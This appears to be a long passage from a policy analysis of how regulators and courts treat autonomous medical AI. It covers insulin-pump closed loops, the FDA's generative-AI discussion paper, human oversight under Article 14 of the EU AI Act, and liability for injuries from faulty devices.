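Autonomous diagnostic tools lack the feedback loop that lets an insulin controller correct its errors. If the controller gives too little insulin, glucose rises and it can give more. A diagnostic tool that calls a cancerous mole harmless gets no further information about that mole before it moves on to the next patient, and the first sign of the error may come a year later, when the patient returns with a larger mole.

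Diagnostic tools cannot correct their own errors, as controllers often can, but they are easier to test before use. Researchers can run a new version on 50,000 old X-rays and compare its answers with what later happened to the patients, because the software's answer does not change the X-ray. A controller's doses change the readings that follow, so researchers cannot use old records to find out what would have happened under a different controller.

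Audits make up for only part of the missing feedback. Suppose an X-ray tool clears 10,000 images a year and wrongly clears 10 of them. A radiologist who rechecks a random 5% would find an average of one error every two years, and would have about a 60% chance of finding none in any given year. Following up all the patients, for instance by checking a cancer registry a year later, would work better, but by then the delay may have harmed some of them.

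The test results of autonomous diagnostic systems therefore support the view that mandatory review is unnecessary for some AI, but this support depends very little on the record of insulin pumps.

### How the FDA might judge generative AI

Generative AI produces new content, such as text, instead of choosing from a fixed set of answers. In August 2026, the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* opened a discussion of how to evaluate devices that use it. The document is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

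The FDA proposes to judge risk on two axes. One is what the device does, from giving information, through directing the user towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision and finally acting alone. The other is how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports these examples:

| What the device does | Lower risk | Higher risk |
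|---|---|---|
| Informs or directs the user | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care, or how to change basal insulin |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A device can direct someone without using words like "should". Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that advice becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, and that adding "talk to your doctor" does not change that. A chatbot that tells a patient to take four more units of insulin tonight is directing treatment, even with a disclaimer.

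The grid's axes leave out how quickly an error can be detected and corrected. An insulin pump would be near the same corner as automated stroke treatment, because both act alone and can kill. But a pump can reduce its next dose five minutes later, whereas a clot-dissolving drug can cause a fatal brain bleed that doctors may be unable to stop. A third axis for the speed of correction would separate the two and better reflect why closed loops have worked.

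### Testing software like a doctor

Engineers can test a pump's controller across the range of glucose readings it might receive, but they can't do the same for software that accepts any sentence a patient might type. The FDA notes that nobody tests doctors on every case they might see either, and it is considering a similar "competency-based" approach for generative devices. The device would first undergo a large set of automated tests, which the FDA calls benchmarking. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups. The examples below imagine an assistant that adjusts blood pressure pills.

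| Group | What the tests cover | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within its role, admitting uncertainty | A patient asking about pills mentions chest pain |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | The usual dose is too high for a patient with kidney disease |
| Generalisability | Consistent answers, equal performance across groups | The same case, reworded or in a different dialect |
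| Conduct of agents | Planning, noticing faulty tools, stopping for human approval before irreversible actions | The pharmacy's system fails to save a prescription |

Sending too many or too few people to hospital would count as a failure. The company would have to test the finished product, not just the language model inside it.

Consistency matters more for an AI assistant than for a conventional controller. If an assistant gives a safe answer 99% of the time, and errors are independent, a patient who asks ten questions has about a 10% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. An assistant can therefore score well on single questions but poorly over whole conversations.

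The device would then go through *clinical confirmation*. The FDA lists five methods for this, in increasing order of rigour: tests on past patients' data, "shadow" use in which the software runs but staff don't see its output, conversations with actors playing patients, expert judgement of real cases, and a prospective study. Riskier devices would need more, but not every device would need a prospective study.

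Shadow use suits diagnosis better than treatment. Suppose an assistant would have doubled a patient's dose of a blood pressure drug, but the doctor left it unchanged. The next week's blood pressure reflects the doctor's choice, and the assistant bases its next recommendation on that reading. Shadow use therefore can't test how the assistant responds to the effects of its own decisions, which is the main thing a trial of a treatment loop needs to test.

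The comparison with doctors also has a weakness. An exam predicts how a doctor will behave partly because doctors also share years of supervised practice and common sense, among other things. A doctor who can calculate a difficult dose will almost certainly notice that a patient weight of 700 kilograms is an error, but software that can do the same calculation might not. The FDA's tests include implausible values, but someone has to think of each kind of mistake that a competent doctor would never make. The model's training data may also have included public test questions, so a high score could reflect memory instead of skill.

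### Approving sooner and watching longer

The FDA is also considering whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies might repeat the original tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and look for declining performance. Innolitics, which sells regulatory and engineering services to companies that make such devices, strongly favours this trade, and one of its staff proposed it at an FDA hearing in 2024. It argues that a trial tests only one version of the product, whereas monitoring continues as the product and its users change. It also says openly that the trade would save device makers money.

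The argument for relying on monitoring after release is good for faults that are frequent, mild and easy to notice. It is much weaker for software that starts stroke treatment, because patients would die before the fault was found. The record of insulin pumps depended on both trials and monitoring. Manufacturers first tested the pumps in clinical trials, though not always randomised ones, and monitoring then caught faults that the trials had missed.

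Monitoring also has to cover changes that the device maker didn't make. Many generative products use a language model from another company, which may update it. The FDA asks how device makers would detect such updates, and raises the possibility of a voluntary confidential file in which model developers could describe their models and promise notice of changes. Innolitics has suggested rerunning a fixed set of tests every night. That would probably catch a large change in behaviour by the next morning, but it could miss a rare dangerous answer.

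Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not mention the distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms. The omission makes some sense, because locking a language model keeps the software the same, but its answers to patients can still vary.

### Is any generative device in use?

MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, but according to Innolitics, the FDA cleared an UpDoc product containing a language model in December 2025. The discrepancy may come from different definitions. In UpDoc's product, the language model handles the conversation, with a fixed protocol at the core and a clinician supervising. If the protocol makes the medical decisions, the design resembles a learned controller inside a safety layer and is a sensible way to use a language model without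 trusting it to choose the treatment.

Other generative products keep a human in the loop for now. In 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but is not approval, to two tools that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Oxipit's older kind of AI works without that check, but it only clears normal images, a narrower task that was easier to automate fully.

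### What the comments said

The FDA took comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but says companies can't reliably tell where a product belongs on them. It calls for objective criteria with worked examples, and for requirements that rise gradually, because a sharp boundary would tempt companies to design products to fit the boundary rather than to address the risk. It also objects to treating software for patients as riskier by default. It argues that risk depends on how an output leads to action, including how urgent the decision is and whether a qualified person reviews it.

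The Chamber would also drop the idea of general "competency" and have companies show how well a device does each task it is intended for. The Chamber represents businesses that would have to pay for the testing, but its criticism is fair, and the change would make the evidence more like that for closed-loop devices. For example, trials show that an insulin pump controls glucose in particular groups of patients, and nobody certifies the pump as competent in diabetes generally.

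The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. That is looser than the policy it adopted in June, under which AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". Risk-based oversight could let AI renew a low-risk prescription by itself, which the June policy, read literally, would not allow.

Covington says the FDA has not yet explained how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing device classes. An answer may take a while, judging by the FDA's earlier work on AI devices. The agency published its first discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

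### From advice to action

An *AI agent* is software that plans and carries out a task in several steps, often by operating other programs. An agent might read a patient's messages, look up blood tests, change a prescription and book a follow-up. *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare* (Freyer and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulation designed for static devices does not suit agents, and calls for adaptive oversight and more flexible routes to approval. The FDA cites the article as a source for its competency-based approach.

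Flexibility is reasonable for software whose tasks change, but makes it harder to tell what the safety evidence covers. A pump's assurance case works because the pump has only one function.

Medication adjustment is the closest agents come to a closed loop. NYU Langone has built an AI assistant for patients who measure their blood pressure at home. A human still takes part in each medication change, but Devin Mann, NYU's director of digital health innovation, expects that to end within five years. Testa says patients can take six to nine months to reach their target under current care, mostly because they have to wait for the health system between small dose changes.

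This proposal does well on the five conditions. Blood pressure is measurable, guidelines limit the choice of drugs and doses, and if the software fails, the patient can usually stay on the current dose while the clinic takes over. Feedback is slower than with a pump, but the treatment is slower too. The main gap is that cuff readings can miss harm from the treatment. Some blood pressure drugs can raise potassium to dangerous levels or impair the kidneys, and an older patient whose pressure is normal when seated may faint on standing up. A safe system would need blood tests and questions about dizziness, and would have to stop raising the dose if either was missing.

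Here, though, a clinician could approve every change. If 1,000 patients each needed a two-minute decision every two weeks, the work would take about 17 hours a week. That is expensive but possible, unlike approving an insulin dose every five minutes. NYU's case for automation therefore depends on a shortage of staff and the harm from delay, and NYU has to show that removing the clinician is better than hiring one for two days a week.

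Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has additional concerns about agents that could control other medical devices. Suppose an agent manages the settings of the insulin pump from the stuck-sensor example. With a cap of 3 units an hour, a half-hour fault could lower glucose by 50 mg/dL. If the agent responded to high readings by raising the cap to 6 units an hour, the same fault could lower glucose by 125 mg/dL. The pump would still work as its manufacturer had tested it, but the safety case would no longer hold. An agent should therefore be able to choose only among settings that the pump's manufacturer has shown to be safe, and should have no access to the limits themselves.

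General care lacks even an agreed target. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical agent managing a 67-year-old with advanced pancreatic cancer. The patient wants aggressive treatment, but the agent recommends palliative care because more chemotherapy would be very toxic and extend survival only a little. Giving the treatment might respect the patient's wishes and also hasten death, and no sensor can show which choice is right.

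Bisson and colleagues want a named human to be able to question and reject an agent's decisions, and would require a human to step in for high-risk or irreversible actions. They also propose a separate "ethical reasoning" program to review the agent's choices and keep a record, which would help an investigator. The review is a weaker safeguard than a pump's dose limiter, because nobody can verify ethical advice by arithmetic, and the program may make the same mistake as the agent if their models are similar.

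### How far the precedent goes

Supporters of carrying the precedent over can argue that doctors and regulators accepted closed loops because the measured risk was acceptable, not because the software was simple. On this view, if a learned system has an equally low risk, it would be arbitrary to require a clinician to approve a dose just because a neural network chose it. Retinal screening shows that software can be accepted even without a feedback loop. Medicine also lets doctors who have completed exams and supervised practice act without someone approving each decision, so it could do the same for software that passes comparable tests.

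The reply is that the five conditions both kept the measured risk low and made the evidence convincing. Engineers could test a stuck sensor on a thousand virtual patients because they had equations for glucose, but they have no equations for a frightened patient who leaves out a symptom and asks about something else. A general agent also has no dose cap to limit the harm from an error nobody predicted. Its usual fallback is to call a clinician, who may be unavailable if the hospital wanted the agent because it was short of clinicians.

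The case for carry-over is stronger for narrow systems than for general agents. Much of the insulin pump's record applies to a learned insulin controller with a verified limiter, and some of it applies to an assistant that adjusts blood pressure pills by protocol. Almost none of it applies to an agent that chooses among all medical treatments, even if the same company makes the agent and it scores well on the same exams.

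The most useful new evidence would come from trials that randomise patients to the same AI with or without a clinician's approval. Most trials compare AI with ordinary care, which can't show what the approval adds. If 1% of patients had a serious harm with approval, a trial would need about 7,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5% without it. Large health systems could enrol that many patients with high blood pressure, but probably not with rarer conditions.

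For generative devices, regulators also need to know whether test scores predict mistakes in practice. The FDA could rely on the tests with more confidence if products with higher scores made fewer errors in audited conversations with real patients. If scores and errors were unrelated, passing the tests would not justify removing the clinician.

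## What the law requires and who answers for harm

No general law in the European Union, the United States or Great Britain requires a person to approve each dose that a medical device gives. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest, because it requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them during use. Lawyers could read it as requiring someone who can step in at any moment, or as allowing manufacturers to comply largely through design. Article 14 does not apply to medical devices until August 2028, so no court has had to choose between these readings.

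### Which closed-loop devices the AI Act covers

The Act's definition of an AI system depends partly on whether the software infers from its inputs how to generate an output. The preamble excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. A PID controller is therefore probably not an AI system, and neither is a fuzzy-logic controller whose rules came from diabetes nurses. A neural network trained on glucose records clearly is one. Model predictive control is harder to classify, because engineers write the equations but a product such as CamAPS FX keeps re-estimating the user's insulin sensitivity from data.

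The main official guidance on how the Act fits with device law is *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), which is not legally binding. The European Commission published it, but it comes from the AI Board and the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), two bodies of national representatives. It treats an AI device as high-risk if a *notified body*, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale, has to assess it. That covers every AI device in class IIa or above. Therapeutic closed-loop systems are in class III, so any that use AI are high-risk.

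If the AI is only one part of a device, it must also be a "safety component". In 2026, EU lawmakers narrowed that term to exclude software that only automates a task or makes it more convenient. An insulin controller is still a safety component because the new definition includes any component whose failure endangers health.

The Act has gaps, however. When a hospital makes a device for its own patients under the in-house exemption, MDCG does not count it as high-risk, because no notified body assesses it. People who build their own insulin systems at home are also largely outside the Act, because its definition of a "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use.

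Whether Article 14 applies depends on how the controller works and who made it, and much less on what it can do to the patient. A PID pump can also give a fatal overdose. The official reason for the distinction is that the AI Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and leaves the rest to device law. That reasoning makes sense for bias but is less convincing for oversight, since a sleeping patient cannot supervise either kind of pump.

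### What Article 14 asks for

Manufacturers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly any that remain after the manufacturer has met the Act's other requirements. Device engineers would call these residual risks.

Oversight must be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The article does not explain how autonomy should affect oversight. More autonomy could call for closer supervision, because the system does more by itself, or for less reliance on supervision, because people may be unable to keep up with it. The manufacturer can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

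The people assigned to oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar

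A separate article requires deployers, usually hospitals, to make sure that the people they assign have the necessary competence, training and authority, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*.

### Does someone have to be able to step in?

The argument for a strict reading of Article 14 starts with the words "effectively" and "during". An insulin pump is in use overnight, and it is odd to call oversight effective if everyone who could override the pump is asleep. A clinic that reviews the data three months later cannot reverse the dose. MDCG also says that manufacturers should design high-risk devices to allow human intervention in critical decisions. The Act already has separate requirements for accuracy and robustness, and Article 14 would add little to them if a well-designed dose limit counted as human oversight.

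Supporters of a more flexible reading can point out that the article requires only that people be able to oversee the system, and that they have the listed powers where appropriate and proportionate. They can also cite its last paragraph, which covers remote identification by face or other biometric data. With some exceptions, that paragraph requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers evidently knew how to require approval before action, but they did not require it for medical devices.

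That paragraph is a strong argument against the view that Article 14 requires a human in the loop, but a weaker one against wanting a human on the loop who is awake and able to intervene.

MDCG offers more support for the flexible reading. It treats human oversight as a way of controlling risk, in the familiar order of safe design, protective measures and information. It also wants built-in constraints that the system cannot override. In one example, the software of a highly autonomous surgical robot should not let a person intervene in critical parts of the operation if that would put the patient at risk. This is hard to reconcile with its advice about allowing intervention in critical decisions, unless the decision to allow it depends on whether intervening would help.

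The flexible reading seems to me better for patients than the strict one, but a manufacturer cannot satisfy the article with design limits alone, because the article requires that people be able to act.

On this reading, an insulin pump would need a way to suspend delivery, a display that the user understands and alarms that can wake someone, but not a person who stays awake all night. The pump would still have to be "effectively" overseen, so a manufacturer could not rely on a sleeping user as its safeguard against a stuck sensor and would have to deal with that risk by design.

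The Act is also vague about who the overseer is at home. Article 14 refers to people assigned to oversee the system, which suits a hospital with staff. A patient using a pump privately is not a deployer, and MDCG warns against equating "deployer" with "user" in device law, a term that includes lay people. The clinic that prescribed the pump might be the deployer, but it hardly uses the pump under its own authority while the patient sleeps at home. The manufacturer's design duties apply either way, but the duty to assign a competent overseer may apply to nobody.

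### A stop button for an implant

The stop provision is awkward for devices that keep people alive, because a stopped defibrillator leaves its patient unprotected. "Safe state" can only sensibly mean the least dangerous state available, which for some implants is continued operation.

A stop control can also fail. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about Boston Scientific pacemakers and defibrillators. The magnetic switch for suspending a defibrillator's shocks could stick, leaving dangerous rhythms untreated. A manufacturer that adds an override to satisfy Article 14 therefore has to analyse it as a possible hazard, like any other component.

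### How medical devices stayed in the Act

The AI Act divides product laws into two lists. AI in products covered by the first list, Section A, must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Most of the Act does not apply to products covered by the second list, Section B, but similar requirements are supposed to be added to the laws on that list later.

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B, as part of a wider revision of device law. *Medical devices*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), explains that an evaluation had concluded that the existing device rules caused unnecessary costs and delayed patients' access to devices. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, the high-risk requirements would have stopped applying directly, and the Commission would only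 have had to take them into account when writing more detailed device rules.

In March 2026 Parliament voted for the move in its position on a separate bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI. But on 7 May negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed to keep medical devices in Section A and move machinery to Section B. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared on 24 July. It applies the high-risk requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act had set.

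Two provisions could still weaken Article 14 in practice. The first requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where manufacturers can skip some of the AI Act's requirements because device law protects people at least as well. Article 14 is among the requirements it can limit. Hogan Lovells notes that the Medical Device Regulation contains no human oversight requirement, but the Commission could still decide that safe design, alarms and usability testing protect patients equally well. Critics of mandatory oversight have long made a similar argument.

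The hospital's duty to assign competent overseers is not on the list of requirements that the Commission can limit. A hospital could therefore have to supervise a device that its manufacturer no longer had to design for supervision.

The other provision is a grace period. If a manufacturer lawfully sells even one unit of a model before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This spares manufacturers from recertifying products that already work, but it may discourage improvements. A company that wanted to replace an old controller with a safer one would have to weigh the cost of complying with all the new requirements.

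The dispute has since returned to the revision of device law, where the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expected lawmakers mainly to settle how the two laws fit together. In Calea Europeană's *Comisarul european pentru sănătate*, the health commissioner, Olivér Várhelyi, still described a plan to put all the AI rules for devices into device law.

Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions, as Calea Europeană reported in *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants to remove duplicate requirements and have the Commission write AI rules specifically for devices. It also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices, which would partly address the German Medical Association's fear that nobody in a hospital would be responsible for it. The full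 Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, before negotiating with the member states. So Article 14, though currently the law for medical devices, could change again before it applies to any of them.

### The United States

American device law has no general requirement for human oversight. The FDA's closed-loop guidance is optional, and the agency's binding controls for insulin controllers do not require anyone to approve a dose. A clinician's review can, however, take software out of device regulation.

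Under a law Congress passed in 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals from a sensor. It must work with medical information about a patient or with general medical knowledge. It must support a health professional's decisions, not a patient's. It must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

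The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. A program that recommends a blood pressure drug may not be a device if it shows the doctor the patient's readings, the guideline it followed and the evidence behind it, but it is one if it gives the same recommendation without a usable explanation. The revised guidance also relaxes the FDA's position on software that gives only one recommendation. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

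A closed-loop controller does not qualify for this exemption, because it analyses a sensor signal and acts on the result instead of advising a professional. It remains a device even if a doctor watches it constantly.

The exemption depends on whether a clinician could review the recommendation, and nobody has to show that clinicians do so or that they catch errors. Doctors often accept wrong advice in experiments, so this is a weak basis for exempting software whose mistakes could be serious. The exemption also gives companies a reason to leave the last step to a doctor, as critics of mandatory review complain.

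Individual states can go further. California, for example, requires a licensed clinician to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. That rule covers decisions about paying for treatment, not devices that deliver it.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain has no equivalent of Article 14. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates closed-loop devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which put safe design ahead of alarms and warnings, as EU law does. In December 2023 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommended hybrid closed-loop systems for many people with type 1 diabetes, so the health service in England pays for treatment in which nobody approves each dose. The MHRA set up a national commission in 2025 to advise on new rules for medical AI. British companies will still have to meet Article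 14 for AI devices they sell in the EU.

### A faulty dose that nobody could stop

Suppose a woman with type 1 diabetes uses the insulin pump from the earlier stuck-sensor example, after the battery-saving update doubled the time the pump takes to detect a frozen reading. One night the sensor sticks at a high value, and the pump gives her too much insulin before it detects the fault. No low-glucose alarm sounds. She has a seizure in her sleep and suffers a lasting brain injury.

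National laws differ, but in most European countries her claims would look roughly like this:

| Party | What someone would have to prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The pump was defective and the defect caused the injury | Liable, even if its engineers were careful |
| Hospital | Its staff or procedures were careless | Not liable, unless it had received a warning about the update and failed to pass it on |
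| Clinician | The prescription or settings were careless | Not liable, if the settings suited her |
| Patient | Her own carelessness contributed to the injury | No reduction in compensation, because sleeping is not careless |

The manufacturer's liability falls under product liability law, which the EU revised in 2024. The new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that the pump was safe when it left the factory if an update the manufacturer controlled later made it unsafe.

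The patient still has to prove her case, which is difficult when the manufacturer has the design files. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the pump was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the pump did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury. Once Article 14 applies, a missing or unusable oversight function could help a patient win compensation if it was relevant to the harm.

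Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. It would fail here because frozen sensors are a well-known hazard and the manufacturer could have calculated the effect of its own update. It would be more likely to succeed if the harm came from a new kind of fault in a learned controller, the kind of hazard that most worries supporters of oversight.

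If different companies had made the sensor, the pump and the controller, she could sue any company whose defective part contributed to the harm. Each can be liable for the full amount, so she would not have to work out each one's share of the blame.

National law still governs claims against hospitals, which usually require proof of negligence. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made some of these claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably covers the pump, since it is a physical product with software inside. It is uncertain whether the Act covers software supplied on its own.

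The result could be quite different in the United States. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a heart catheter that burst, the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state injury claims over the safety of devices that have gone through premarket approval. A patient can still sue if the manufacturer broke federal requirements. Implanted defibrillators go through premarket approval, but newer insulin controllers generally take a less demanding FDA route that gives manufacturers much less protection from lawsuits. So the manufacturers of some of the riskiest devices are the hardest to sue, and an injured patient may have to look for a mistake by the doctor or hospital instead.

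### Who should pay when the machine decides

In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020), Michael Abràmoff and two colleagues argue that whoever makes an autonomous AI should be liable for the harm it causes when clinicians use it properly and for its approved purpose. Abràmoff is an ophthalmologist who founded the company behind IDx-DR. Under this principle, a family doctor who buys a retinal screening tool because she cannot read retinal images should not be liable for the tool's readings. The American Medical Association has taken a similar position and wants developers of autonomous systems to carry suitable insurance.

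Both have an interest in the principle, since doctors would prefer somebody else to be liable and a company that accepts liability can sell its product more easily. But the principle also puts the cost on the party best able to prevent the harm. Suppose 30,000 people use the faulty pump, three of them suffer a serious injury each year, and each injury costs €2 million. Faster fault detection would prevent all three injuries and cost €50 per user per year, or €1.5 million. If the manufacturer had to pay the €6 million in compensation, it would save €4.5 million a year by fixing the pump. If doctors' insurers paid instead, the manufacturer would save €1.5 million a year by not fixing it, and the doctors could not change the software themselves.

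The principle needs adjusting for closed loops, because a dose depends on the clinician's settings as well as the controller. If a clinician ignored the instructions and set a cap suitable for someone half as sensitive to insulin as the patient, the clinician should answer for that. The principle also does little for patients if the manufacturer is a small company that goes bankrupt after its first serious fault, so the insurance matters.

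### Does a human in the loop make anyone accountable?

Supporters of mandatory oversight argue that somebody must answer for each treatment, but that person may have no better information than the controller. Suppose the pump had been in a hospital and a nurse had to approve each dose increase. If she saw the same false reading and approved the increase, the patient would still be injured, and she would be the named person who authorised the overdose.

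Under the EU directive, the nurse's approval would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, because a third party's contribution does not lower a manufacturer's liability for a defect. The manufacturer might still argue that the nurse alone caused the injury, or try to recover some of the money from the hospital. American manufacturers of prescription products may have a further argument, since they can often meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is then expected to protect the patient.

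Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in the nurse's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's examples, which include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, a human operator with limited control takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

The charge is fair against the approval button, but not against all human oversight. If an anaesthetist hears an alarm that the propofol controller has lost its signal, has several minutes and a working manual control, and keeps reading her phone, she should answer for what happens next. The four conditions that van de Sande and colleagues set for meaningful oversight (knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene) are also a good test of whether someone deserves blame. The anaesthetist met all four, but the nurse could not have known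 that the reading was false.

An injured patient may also want more than compensation. A manufacturer can pay without explaining what happened, particularly if it settles out of court and asks for confidentiality. The injured woman's family may then have no one but her clinician to ask what went wrong and whether she should go back on the pump.
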